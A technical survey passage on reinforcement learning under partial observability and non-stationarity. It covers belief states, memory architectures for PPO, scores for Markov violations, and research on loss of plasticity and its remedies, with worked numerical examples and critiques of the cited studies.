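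Ghosh and colleagues construct a case in which the best cautious policy is very different from the policies that are best once the environment is known. The agent faces one of two equally likely environments. An action called "stay" always gives a reward of 0. Of two "switch" actions, one gives 1 and the other −2, and the environment determines which. An agent without memory loses 0.5 per step on average with either switch, so its best policy is to stay forever. Staying is not optimal in either environment, so no mixture of the two environments' optimal policies would ever choose it.

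An agent that remembers its last reward can try one switch and then keep to whichever action earns more. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns $-0.5 + 0.99 \times 100 = 98.5$ on average, against 0 for staying. This works because a wrong switch loses little and the agent can identify the environment from the resulting reward. If a wrong switch lost 200 instead of 2, the trial would lose slightly more on average than it gained. The trial would also be useless if the environment changed at random at every step, since the last reward would not help predict the next.

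NS-Gym's tests of planning methods show that caution can help in one environment and hurt in another. RATS is a tree search that chooses actions by their worst outcomes. In FrozenLake, with no notification of the change, it reached the goal in 60%, 88% and 97% of episodes when moves went as intended with probability 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 11%, 25% and 53% for ordinary tree search. On Bridge, a grid where the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole, RATS averaged −0.01 at probability 0.8, while ordinary tree search averaged 0.64. RATS's scores hardly varied, which suggests that it nearly always used up its 200 steps without falling or reaching a goal. Caution did not guarantee safety either, since RATS averaged −0.98 at probability 0.4.

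*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) compares policies by their value in the worst of many possible environments. Policies optimised for a single environment did very well there and generally poorly elsewhere. On one benchmark, the best of them had a worst-case value of −180 over a small group of environments and −284 over the full set. A policy optimised for the worst case in the same small group reached −149 over that group and −220 over the full set, so worst-case training also helped in environments it had not trained on. Optimising for the worst case over the full set raised the full-set value to −206.

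A frozen policy can instead identify the current condition from its recent history. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) describes policies that receive a fixed number of past observations and actions, from which they can infer hidden properties of the environment. It cites a four-legged robot that crossed varied terrain this way. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), the history also includes past rewards, and the policy adapts to tasks it never trained on while its weights stay fixed. Memory alone is not enough. If friction stayed constant throughout training, inferring it from past slips earned no extra reward, so training did not reinforce this skill.

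## What goes wrong when observations hide part of the state?

A policy that receives only the current observation has to treat two situations alike if they produce the same observation, even when they call for different actions. The standard model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and a function $O(o \mid s', a)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Although the hidden states still satisfy the Markov assumption, the observations generally don't, so older observations can help to predict the next one.

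An ideal agent would condense its history into a belief state, which assigns a probability $b_t(s)$ to each state the agent might be in. After an action $a_t$ and a new observation $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)\, \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so an optimal policy needs no other memory.

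Computing the belief exactly requires the functions $p$ and $O$, which PPO doesn't learn, so researchers usually train a neural network to learn a substitute. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this substitute as a memory function $m_t = \mu(o_t, a_t, m_{t-1})$, which updates a fixed-size list of numbers at every step. Training adjusts what information those numbers store, but nothing forces them to match the true probabilities.

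### A hidden current

Suppose a vessel has to reach a dock in a current that runs left or right with equal probability, a much simplified version of navigation in moving water. The vessel cannot observe the current directly. Its chance of success depends on how it steers:

| Action | Current runs left | Current runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Steer right | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Steer left | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Steer straight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

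Without memory, the vessel can do no better than steer to one side. Steering right succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, as does steering left or choosing randomly between the two. Steering straight gives 0.5.

If the vessel can measure its drift before committing to a course, and each reading independently gives the correct direction 80% of the time, then after one reading the belief in the more likely direction is 0.8. Steering against that direction succeeds with probability $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. This probability rises to 0.83 with three readings and 0.89 with nine, and approaches 0.9 with more.

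The vessel needs to remember only $d$, the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings, because the odds that the current runs left are $4^d$ to 1. The task becomes harder if the current can reverse. With a 10% chance of reversal at each step, a belief of 0.99 that the current runs left falls to 0.892 before the next reading arrives, so the vessel must give older readings less weight to estimate the direction well.

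### What happens inside PPO

Suppose a PPO policy without memory has settled on steering right, and success earns a reward of 1. From the same observation, its expected return is 0.9 when the current runs left and 0.2 when it runs right. Like the walking robot's critic, which could not observe friction, this policy's critic cannot observe the current, so it learns to predict the average, which is 0.55 if both directions are equally common.

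The true advantage of steering right is zero in either current, because the policy always steers right anyway. But the estimated advantage averages $0.9 - 0.55 = +0.35$ in one current and $0.2 - 0.55 = -0.35$ in the other. More data or a larger critic network would not remove this error, because the critic would still converge to 0.55. The outcome's variance around 0.55 is 0.2475, and the hidden current contributes 0.1225 of it, or about half of the noise in the estimated advantages.

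These errors cancel over many episodes, but little is left for PPO to learn from. Steering right and steering left are equally good on average, and steering straight is only 0.05 worse. Chance can easily outweigh a difference this small. If the current runs left in 55 of 100 episodes, steering right is worth 0.585 on average in that batch and steering left 0.515, so PPO shifts towards steering right. An imbalance at least this large, in either direction, occurs in more than a third of such batches. A bigger batch makes the imbalance smaller but leaves the error of 0.35 in each sample. If every parallel copy of the simulator shares one current that reverses only occasionally, the errors within a batch don't cancel at all, and PPO keeps relearning which way to steer.

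In a simulator, the designer could give the critic the true current and withhold it from the policy. This would remove the 0.35 error and halve the variance, but the policy would still succeed at most 55% of the time, because its input would be the same as before. The policy can exceed 55% only if it receives some record of the drift.

In longer tasks, hidden state also affects how PPO adds up prediction errors to estimate the advantage. With a low $\lambda$, this estimate relies on the critic's prediction for the next observation, which averages over hidden states that earlier observations in the episode may have ruled out. Value estimates made with a low and a high $\lambda$ agree when observations are Markov but usually differ otherwise. $\lambda$-discrepancy, one of the algorithms Tao and colleagues tested, trains the memory to reduce this difference.

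### Two scores for Markov violations

A low reward does not reveal whether an agent lacks information or has simply learned badly. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a separate test of whether older observations help to predict new ones. It relies on partial correlation, the strength of the linear relationship between two variables after subtracting the influence of others. Let $c_{ijk}$ be the partial correlation between component $i$ of the current observation and component $j$ from $k$ steps earlier, and let $p_{ijk}$ be its p-value, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance. For $N$ components and lags of up to 5 steps, the score is

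$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \sum_{k=2}^{5} (k-1)\, |c_{ijk}|\, (-\ln p_{ijk})}{N^2 \sum_{k=2}^{5} (k-1)}$$

The numerator sums only the statistically significant correlations. It leaves out lag 1, because in a Markov process each step can depend on the one before it.

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the observation has four components and the denominator is $16 \times 10 = 160$. One correlation of 0.28 at lag 3 with a p-value of $10^{-6}$ adds $2 \times 0.28 \times 13.8 / 160 = 0.048$ to the score. The same correlation with a p-value of $10^{-12}$ adds twice as much. Because p-values shrink as a recording gets longer, the score depends partly on how much data the researcher collected.

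Mysore trained PPO on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot while corrupting or removing parts of the observation. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to CartPole's pole angle or speed cut the reward considerably, yet the score from the test for Markov violations stayed near zero. Mysore concluded that independent noise often leaves the Markov property intact. This interpretation gives the test too much credit, because the history does help when each reading of the angle has its own independent error: several readings together give a better estimate than the latest one alone.

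Errors that carried over from one step to the next raised the score and lowered the reward. On CartPole, scores of about 0.2 to 0.3 went with rewards of 200 to 250, and scores of 0.7 to 0.9 with rewards below 100. But on Acrobot, scores of 0.5 to 0.6 went with near-optimal performance, so no single threshold marks a harmful violation. Some runs had both a low reward and a low score because their episodes ended too early for the test to detect links across several steps. Removing components gave clearer results. CartPole's policy did not need the cart's position, but losing the pole's angle or angular velocity raised the score and cut the reward sharply.

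The main technical weakness of this score is that it can miss non-linear relationships. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a method in two stages. First, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and one from the current step plus the two before it. With $E_{\text{now}}$ and $E_{\text{history}}$ as their mean squared errors on data held back for testing,

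$$\text{score} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{E_{\text{history}}}{E_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

A score of 0.42 means that the history removed 42% of the remaining error.

Mysore evaluated the new score on six tasks with PPO, A2C and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic). SAC could run only on the four tasks with continuous actions, which left 16 pairs of task and algorithm. Mysore ran each pair with ten seeds at six strengths of correlated noise. To test detection, Mysore trained policies on clean observations, recorded their behaviour and added noise to the recordings. To test the harm, Mysore trained new policies with the noise present throughout.

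The score rose with the noise in 7 of the 16 pairs, fell as the noise grew in 8, and showed no significant trend in one. Reward nevertheless fell significantly in 13 of the 16. The PPO results show how badly the two can come apart:

| Task (PPO) | Observation components | Correlation between noise strength and score | Reward without noise | Reward with strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.78 | 1,654 | 336 |
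| CartPole | 4 | 0.55 | 500 | 53 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.07 (not significant) | 2,587 | 227 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −0.50 | −88 | −217 (not significant) |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.64 | 2,487 | 418 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −0.76 | −166 | −1,191 |

Mysore suggests that the results are inverted because the random forest learns the noise pattern itself and leaves nothing for the linear models to find. He expects this mainly when observations have few components and the trained policy moves in a regular way. The number of components cannot fully explain the results, since the score worked on CartPole, which has 4, and failed on Walker2d, which has 17. Regular movement fits the data better, because on Hopper and Walker2d the score tracked the noise only with A2C, which had learned both tasks poorly.

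A simpler explanation, which Mysore did not test, may be that a trained policy holds the pendulum almost still, so its noisy observation is roughly a constant plus the noise. Each error in this noise depends only on the previous error, so the noise is itself Markov. The more the noise dominates, the closer the observations come to being Markov, even though they contain almost nothing useful for control. If so, a low score can correctly measure whether history helps to predict observations without showing whether history helps the agent earn reward.

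The drop in reward is also hard to attribute to correlation between the errors because, as Mysore acknowledges, the strongly correlated noise was also larger. The paper's formula gives it a standard deviation of about 2.3 at the strongest setting. A CartPole episode normally ends when the pole tilts by more than about 0.21 radians, so a typical error in the angle would be about eleven times the largest tilt allowed. Errors of that size would hurt a policy whether or not they were correlated.

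A final experiment hid both velocities in CartPole, and PPO's reward fell from 500 to 43. The score was 0.42 on recordings of a trained policy, correctly indicating missing information, but 0.002 on recordings of a random policy, although the same velocities were missing. The score therefore cannot screen a task before training, and a value near zero does not justify leaving out memory.

### Stacked observations, recurrent networks and transformers

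The simplest remedy is frame stacking, which feeds the policy several recent observations at once. The policy can then infer velocity from two successive angles. In Mysore's CartPole experiment, adding the two previous observations raised PPO's reward from 43 back to 500.

Stacking fails when the relevant evidence is older than the window. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* includes a maze in which a cue at the start of a 128-cell corridor shows which way to turn at the end. A policy that could use only the latest 32 steps chose correctly 51% of the time, no better than chance. Recurrent networks and transformers with longer memories always chose correctly.

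A recurrent network carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, like the running count $d$ in the hidden-current example. The most common designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both learn what to keep and what to overwrite. A transformer instead stores many past steps and learns how much weight to give each one for each decision. The Transformer-XL variant also reuses stored results from earlier stretches of the episode, so it can use information from further back.

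Comparisons between these methods can easily mislead, because each needs its own settings. Tao and colleagues found that on one of their tasks, the best learning rate for recurrent PPO was ten times the best rate for PPO with Transformer-XL, so using the same rate for both would have handicapped at least one of them.

In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) compared PPO-based methods for exploring a simulated computer network in which each observation showed only the result of the latest action. They tuned each method for 250 trials, then trained it with five new seeds. The most successful method, which was also one of the simplest, added a table of everything the agent had discovered so far in the episode. It converged in about 1 million steps, compared with 2 million for Transformer-XL and 4 million for frame stacking and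 the LSTM, and reached the highest reward.

With the table, Transformer-XL or frame stacking, the trained policies needed 15 to 20 steps on average to finish. The LSTM policy needed almost twice as many, and plain PPO far more. The three fastest policies finished at similar speeds but behaved differently, and the Transformer-XL policy tried actions one after another and hardly gathered information. For this task, the table comes close to a hand-made belief state. It works because the designers knew which facts mattered and those facts stayed true throughout the episode. The table never deletes an entry, so the policy would be using outdated information if the network changed midway. Simon and colleagues expect such hand-made records to be brittle in changing environments.

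Tao and colleagues compared PPO without memory, PPO with a GRU and PPO with Transformer-XL on a wider range of tasks. In the tasks where they give details, they searched the same learning rates and values of $\lambda$ for each version. They ran the best settings with 30 seeds. Both versions with memory did better than the one that saw only the current observation, but worse than an agent with more complete information. No method solved the hardest maze, which they left out of the benchmark.

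Comparing a policy that has memory with one that observes the full state is an important control. On the simulated walking tasks Ant and Walker, Tao and colleagues found that a recurrent policy that observed only positions outperformed a policy without memory that observed the full state. The full-state policy already had all the information, so the recurrent policy's advantage must have come from something other than recovering hidden information, such as being easier to train. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend tasks where extra information has been shown to raise the score with the rest of the set-up roughly unchanged. They also suspect that an earlier benchmark showed no benefit from memory in the game Battleship because the methods had not been tuned.

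The same doubt applies to *RLBenchNet* (Smirnov and Gu, 2025), which gave its PPO networks roughly equal numbers of weights but didn't tune them equally. On CartPole with velocities hidden, the LSTM, the GRU and a network given four stacked observations all quickly reached the maximum score, while Transformer-XL learned more slowly. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Transformer-XL and stacking did best. Transformer-XL and Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, learned a maze task that required long memory, but the LSTM and GRU did not. For mazes of this type, however, the transformers used settings recommended in earlier work, which may explain some of their lead.

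No network has consistently performed best with methods other than PPO either, though the older ones have done well. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) found that an LSTM did slightly better than a transformer and Mamba on five Atari games, but noted that more tuning might help the other two. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), replacing a GRU with a transformer of the same memory size reduced performance in every case.

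### Memory when the environment changes

An agent's memory may work well over episodes of the training length but fail in longer episodes or after the environment changes. In another task from *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. Each training task lasted 500 steps in a single room. The researchers then froze the policies and ran them for 4,000 steps, either in one room or with a new room every 500 steps. All the policies had the same training budget and learning method, which was not PPO. The table gives the number of doors reached per 500 steps, averaged over three seeds.

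| Memory | First 500 steps | Last 500 of 4,000 steps, same room | After a change of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 40 steps only | 24.1 | 4.9 | not reported |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Transformer with full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Last 32 steps at most, plus a rewritten summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| Last 32 steps at most, no summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

In the first 500 steps, the GRU, the full-history transformer and the summary performed similarly. After that, in the same room, the GRU and the summary improved on their early rate because they no longer had to search. The 40-step window's performance fell sharply, though its limited memory may not be the only reason, because the network also received step positions beyond those used in training.

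After a change of room, the GRU and the full-history transformer reached no more doors than the policy with no long-term memory. Their memory of the old room was now wrong, and training had never rewarded them for discarding it. The policy that used the summary did better but recovered in only about a third of the new rooms. An explicit change detector could in principle trigger a memory reset, if it detected the change in time.

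### Training with added noise

Another remedy is to add noise to the observations during training, so that the policy learns not to react too strongly to any single reading. Unlike memory, this gives the policy no extra information. In the hidden-current example, a policy without memory would still succeed at most 55% of the time, however much noise its training included.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) compared added noise with recurrence on CartPole and a simulated motorway. Rodić trained each agent for 100,000 steps with five seeds, then tested it under independent errors with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5. Plain PPO's score on CartPole fell from nearly 500 to about 160. Without noise, recurrent PPO scored 229 points below plain PPO, but at the highest noise level it scored 132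 points above.

By these figures, the recurrent policy scored roughly 270 without noise and 290 with the most noise, so it was stable but mediocre. CartPole without noise is fully observable and a recurrent network should be able to reach 500, which suggests that this one was too small or had trained too briefly. Rodić's summary measure of robustness divides by the score without noise, so it favours policies that score low without noise, and a policy that scored 50 at every noise level would get a perfect result.

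On the motorway, plain PPO's score fell from about 30 to 10, while PPO trained with noise still scored over 18 at the highest noise level. PPO that combined noise with recurrence did about equally well. The thesis gives the amount of training noise as both 0.1 and 0.2, and is inconsistent about which variant was the most robust. Its results support the claim that training with noise can help when similar noise appears in deployment, but they don't show which of the two remedies works better.

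### What memory cannot recover

Memory does not help if the observations available before a decision carry no information about the hidden context. Suppose the current flows only near the dock, and the vessel has to choose a direction before it gets there. Every earlier observation is equally likely under both currents, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.5, and the best possible success rate is 0.55 even with a longer window or a larger network.

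In other cases, the agent has to act to get information about the hidden state. In RockSample, one of the tasks Tao and colleagues used, the agent must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, which look the same. It can test a rock with a sensor whose accuracy falls from 100% at close range to 75% at the greatest distance. A policy that never learned to use the sensor would have no useful information to remember about the rocks it has not yet collected.

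A context that was absent from training poses a different problem. An exact belief state that gives a possibility zero probability can never raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence. A learned memory is not bound by this rule, but it has to extrapolate. If a vessel trained only on sideways currents meets one that pushes it backwards, its drift readings may point left and right about equally often. Its memory would then represent the current as equally likely to run left or right, although it runs backwards. If the current runs left at twice the usual strength, the memory may identify the direction correctly, but the vessel may still miss the dock because it never learned to steer hard enough.

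## Why can PPO lose the ability to adapt when it keeps training?

A vessel that never learned to steer against a strong current could still learn to if its policy kept training. When PPO keeps training, the outcomes range from quick recovery after each change to permanent failure, which can happen even in an environment that stays the same. PPO can fail this way even though it discards each batch of experience and always learns from the latest conditions, which seems to make it well suited to adapting.

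An agent that keeps training can fail to adapt in two ways that have similar effects on its reward. Its network may become harder to train, so that it learns little from useful experience, or its behaviour may become so narrow that it no longer collects useful experience.

### Recovery from some changes but not others

In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) compared PPO with deep Q-learning (DQN) in Jelly Bean World, a large grid in which the agent sees only its surroundings. A green item gave a reward of 1 and a red item −1. During 2 million steps without resets, the two rewards repeatedly swapped, abruptly or gradually, over intervals of 1 million or 100,000 steps. The results come from five seeds.

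PPO adapted well when the rewards swapped gradually over 1 million steps. Abrupt swaps at the same interval hurt it more, and abrupt swaps every 100,000 steps were the hardest. DQN broke down on all four schedules. DQN recovered from the abrupt swap at 1 million steps when Steinparz and colleagues shrank its store of old experience and restarted its random exploration at the change, but this required knowing when the change would come.

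They then changed the observations every 500,000 steps, which was long enough for PPO to learn either version separately. Rotating the view by 90 degrees did little harm. Swapping the colours of the items and the background made PPO fail completely, but it recovered at once when the original colours returned.

The instant recovery shows that PPO had kept its old skill. Its failure with the new colours doesn't show that the network could no longer learn, because PPO adapted to them when Steinparz and colleagues trained it with a bonus for reaching observations that a separate model predicted badly. The bonus had a weight of 0.85, against 0.15 for the ordinary reward. Narrow behaviour therefore probably explains at least part of the original failure, but the bonus was present throughout training, so it may also have kept the network easier to train. The reported p-value, about $3 \times 10^{-12}$,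 overstates the certainty because the test treats many points from the same five runs as separate observations.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

An agent forgets when learning something new makes it worse at something it could already do. It loses plasticity when it learns new things less well than it once could. For example, a robot that can walk on concrete might start training on ice. If it learns to walk on ice as quickly as ever but can no longer walk on concrete, it has forgotten. If it can still walk on concrete but can't learn to walk on ice, although a new network could, it has lost plasticity.

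Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, define plasticity by how much of the possible improvement a network achieves with a fixed amount of training. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the difference between the network's current loss on a task and the lowest loss it could reach with any weights. If $t$ updates change the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_t$, the network has achieved the fraction

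$$\rho_t(\theta) = 1 - \frac{\Delta(\theta_t)}{\Delta(\theta)}$$

Plasticity is the average of this fraction over the tasks the network might face. If 1,000 updates once reduced the difference from 10 to 2 but now reduce it only from 10 to 6, the fraction has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. The definition excludes errors caused by the network being too small for the task. Since researchers rarely know the lowest possible loss, they usually compare the old network with a newly initialised one given the same training.

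Supervised learning provides the clearest evidence that the network itself can be the problem, because the experimenter supplies all the data, so poor exploration cannot explain a drop in accuracy. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 2,000 image tasks in a row, each with two new classes to distinguish. The tasks did not get harder on average, but accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, which is about the accuracy of a linear network (one with no hidden layers).

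### The Slippery Ant experiment

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested PPO on a simulated four-legged robot. The policy sets the torques at eight joints, and the reward favours moving forwards with small torques. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. After every 2 million steps, the friction between the feet and the floor changes once the current episode ends, so the robot has to adjust its gait.

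Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code in a 2026 preprint, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They report that friction was drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.02 to 2.00, so half of the floors have friction below 0.2.

Dohare and colleagues ran each method 100 times. Standard PPO performed well for the first 2 million steps and then got steadily worse. With the other methods, the reward dropped each time the friction changed and then recovered. PPO with a specially tuned optimiser did much better than standard PPO, but its performance also declined with each new friction level after the first two changes. PPO with L2 regularisation, alone or combined with continual backpropagation, largely kept its ability to adapt.

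The tuned version changes Adam, the method that turns gradients into weight updates. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

It then changes the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. With the standard values, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ reflects roughly the last 10 gradients and $v$ the last 1,000. If the gradient has long been 1 and suddenly becomes 10, $m$ rises much faster than $v$, and within 20 updates the steps are about five times their normal size. Setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ prevents this, because the square of an average can never exceed the average of the squares, so $m/\sqrt{v}$ stays between −1 and 1. (Grieco and colleagues give the shared value as 0.99 in their main text and 0.9 in their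 appendix.)

L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so each update also pulls every weight slightly towards zero. This stops the weights from growing indefinitely.

Continual backpropagation gives fresh random weights to the units that contribute least. It tracks each hidden unit's contribution by a running average,

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

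where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A unit has a low score if its output is near zero or if the next layer gives that output little weight. At regular intervals, the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score, draws new random incoming weights for it and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network has learned. A new unit starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

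Grieco and colleagues list Slippery Ant settings in which each layer has 256 units, the replacement rate is 0.0001 per update, and new units are protected for 1,000 updates. The algorithm therefore replaces about one unit per layer every 40 updates. PPO makes 160 updates per batch of experience, so each layer gets about four new units per batch. Dohare and colleagues combined this method with a small amount of L2 regularisation because the results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

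### Collapse when the environment stays the same

Dohare and colleagues also trained the robot on a floor with constant friction, in 30 runs of 50 million steps each. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. All four methods performed much as they had when friction changed, so changing friction cannot be the main cause of standard PPO's failure.

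PPO faces changing data even in a constant environment, because training changes the policy that collects the data. As a robot learns to walk, it reaches states it rarely saw before. The critic's predictions also go out of date, because familiar states lead to more reward as the robot falls less often.

L2 regularisation reduced the collapse, but made the weights so small that the policy could not commit to good behaviour. With continual backpropagation, the robot kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

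In the Slippery Ant results, PPO may be both losing existing skills, such as walking on a familiar floor, and learning new ones slowly. Separating these two problems requires a task on which PPO stays stable until the environment changes.

### Remedies for agents with discrete actions

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) provides such a test. The agent moves up, down, left or right through a small maze, collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. Juliani and Ash found no collapse in longer training runs on a single set of mazes, so they attribute later declines to loss of plasticity.

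Juliani and Ash trained PPO for ten rounds, starting with 100 mazes, and changed the task between rounds in one of three ways. The "permute" condition shuffled the parts of the observation, "window" replaced the old mazes with 100 new ones, and "expand" added 100 new mazes to the old ones. They compared an agent that kept its weights with one that restarted from random weights each round.

The agent that kept its weights did clearly worse than the restarted one in the permute and window conditions. The window result is surprising because the new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, yet training on the old mazes had made the network a worse starting point than random weights. In the expand condition, the old weights helped in training, but the agent generalised less well to test mazes.

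Several remedies that had worked in other kinds of learning failed here, and some did worse than no remedy at all:

| Remedy | How it works | Result in the mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the final layer | Gives the output layers new random weights after each change | Failed in all three conditions |
| Plasticity injection | Freezes the old output layer and adds a new trainable one | Worse than no remedy in all three |
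| CReLU | Passes on both the positive and the negative part of each signal, so that no unit goes silent | Worked in window and expand, failed in permute |
| ReDo | Resets inactive units at fixed intervals | Some benefit overall, but worse than no remedy in expand |
| LayerNorm | Rescales the signals within each layer | Solved the problem in training, but did worse than no remedy on permute's test mazes |
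| L2 regularisation | Pulls weights towards zero | Helped in all three |
| Regenerative regularisation | Pulls weights towards their initial values | Helped in all three |
| Soft shrink and perturb | Shrinks all weights slightly at every update and adds small random values | Helped in all three, with the best generalisation |

The successful methods keep the weights close to the distribution they had before training. Juliani and Ash call this group "regenerative". Soft shrink and perturb, for instance, replaces the weights $w$ after each update by

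$$w \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,w + \beta\,w_{\text{new}}$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is a fresh random draw from the initial distribution. With their setting of $\beta = 10^{-6}$, a weight that received no gradient would keep about 37% of its original value after a million updates. Combining this method with LayerNorm gave the best results across the tasks.

The ranking was similar in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent observes only its current room and must improve to reach new ones, so its observations become more varied as it learns. Two regenerative methods raised the reward in this game in a comparison with 20 runs, although the rules never changed.

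The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain because the maze and CoinRun results rest on five seeds, and Juliani and Ash tuned the remedies only in the permute condition. Methods that act at each change also had the advantage of being given its timing. The study didn't test continual backpropagation. The most similar method it tested was ReDo, which also resets little-used units and had mixed results.

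### Proposed causes inside the network

One common explanation is that units become dormant. A ReLU unit, the most common type, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is negative for every observation, the unit always outputs zero and receives no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. When standard PPO trained the Slippery Ant robot on constant friction, most of its network's units became dormant. Continual backpropagation addresses this by replacing such units.

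Growing weights are a second possible cause. They can make the loss harder to optimise. In networks that rescale their signals, they also slow learning, because only the direction of a unit's weight vector matters and the same update turns a longer vector less. An update of size 0.1 at right angles to the vector turns it by about 0.1 radians if its length is 1, but by only about 0.01 radians if its length is 10.

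A third explanation is that different units come to carry the same information. Researchers measure this by the effective rank of a layer, the number of independent directions in which its outputs vary appreciably. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the sum of all singular values of the layer's output matrix, Dohare and colleagues define the effective rank as

$$\text{erank} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

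Four equal shares give a rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a rank of about 1.18, so the layer provides little more than one useful signal for learning something new.

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla et al., 2024) links a collapse in the rank of the network's representations to the failure of clipping, which PPO uses to limit policy changes. If the network represents two states in nearly the same way, an update that makes an action more likely in one also makes it more likely in the other. Clipping cannot prevent this, because it only stops a sample from pushing its own action's probability further past the limit, and updates from other samples can still do so.

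The last of these explanations concerns the curvature of the loss. If the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)w$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 100$, the step lands on the minimum. With $\lambda = 250$, it multiplies $w$ by −1.5, so the weight moves further from the minimum at each step. A learning rate of 0.004 would reach the minimum in one step along this steeper direction, but along a direction with curvature 1 it would close only 0.4% of the remaining distance per step.

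Rosseau and colleagues argue that this kind of imbalance underlies many earlier explanations. In their view, a plastic network can change its outputs about equally easily in every direction. Otherwise, the most sensitive direction limits the learning rate, and the least sensitive one learns slowly. Their remedy keeps each layer from stretching or shrinking signals too much, and it can reactivate dormant ReLU units. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods in supervised and reinforcement learning.

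The evidence for these causes is mostly correlational. When Juliani and Ash compared their remedies, larger weights and more inactive units were both correlated with greater losses of performance. In a statistical model that included five measures, weight size still predicted performance in training, but the number of inactive units did not. On test mazes, only the number of inactive units predicted performance. Large weights may therefore cause the loss of plasticity or only accompany it.

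A supervised experiment also suggests that inactive units, weight growth and low rank do not fully explain plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These networks lost more plasticity than networks trained without it, even though their weight sizes, numbers of inactive units and effective rank were about the same.

### The shrinking spread of actions

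Grieco and colleagues propose a cause specific to policies with continuous actions, such as joint torques. PPO usually samples these actions from a normal distribution. The policy network sets the mean $\mu(s)$ for each state $s$, and a separate learned parameter sets the standard deviation $\sigma$, which determines how widely the robot explores around the mean. The standard deviation tends to shrink during training, because once the mean is near a good action, actions close to the mean get more reward than distant ones.

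For a single action $a$, the log-probability is

$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) = -\ln \sigma - \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

Its derivative with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Let $\xi = (a-\mu)/\sigma$ be the distance of the action from the mean in standard deviations, which is typically about 1 whatever the value of $\sigma$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\xi}{\sigma}$$

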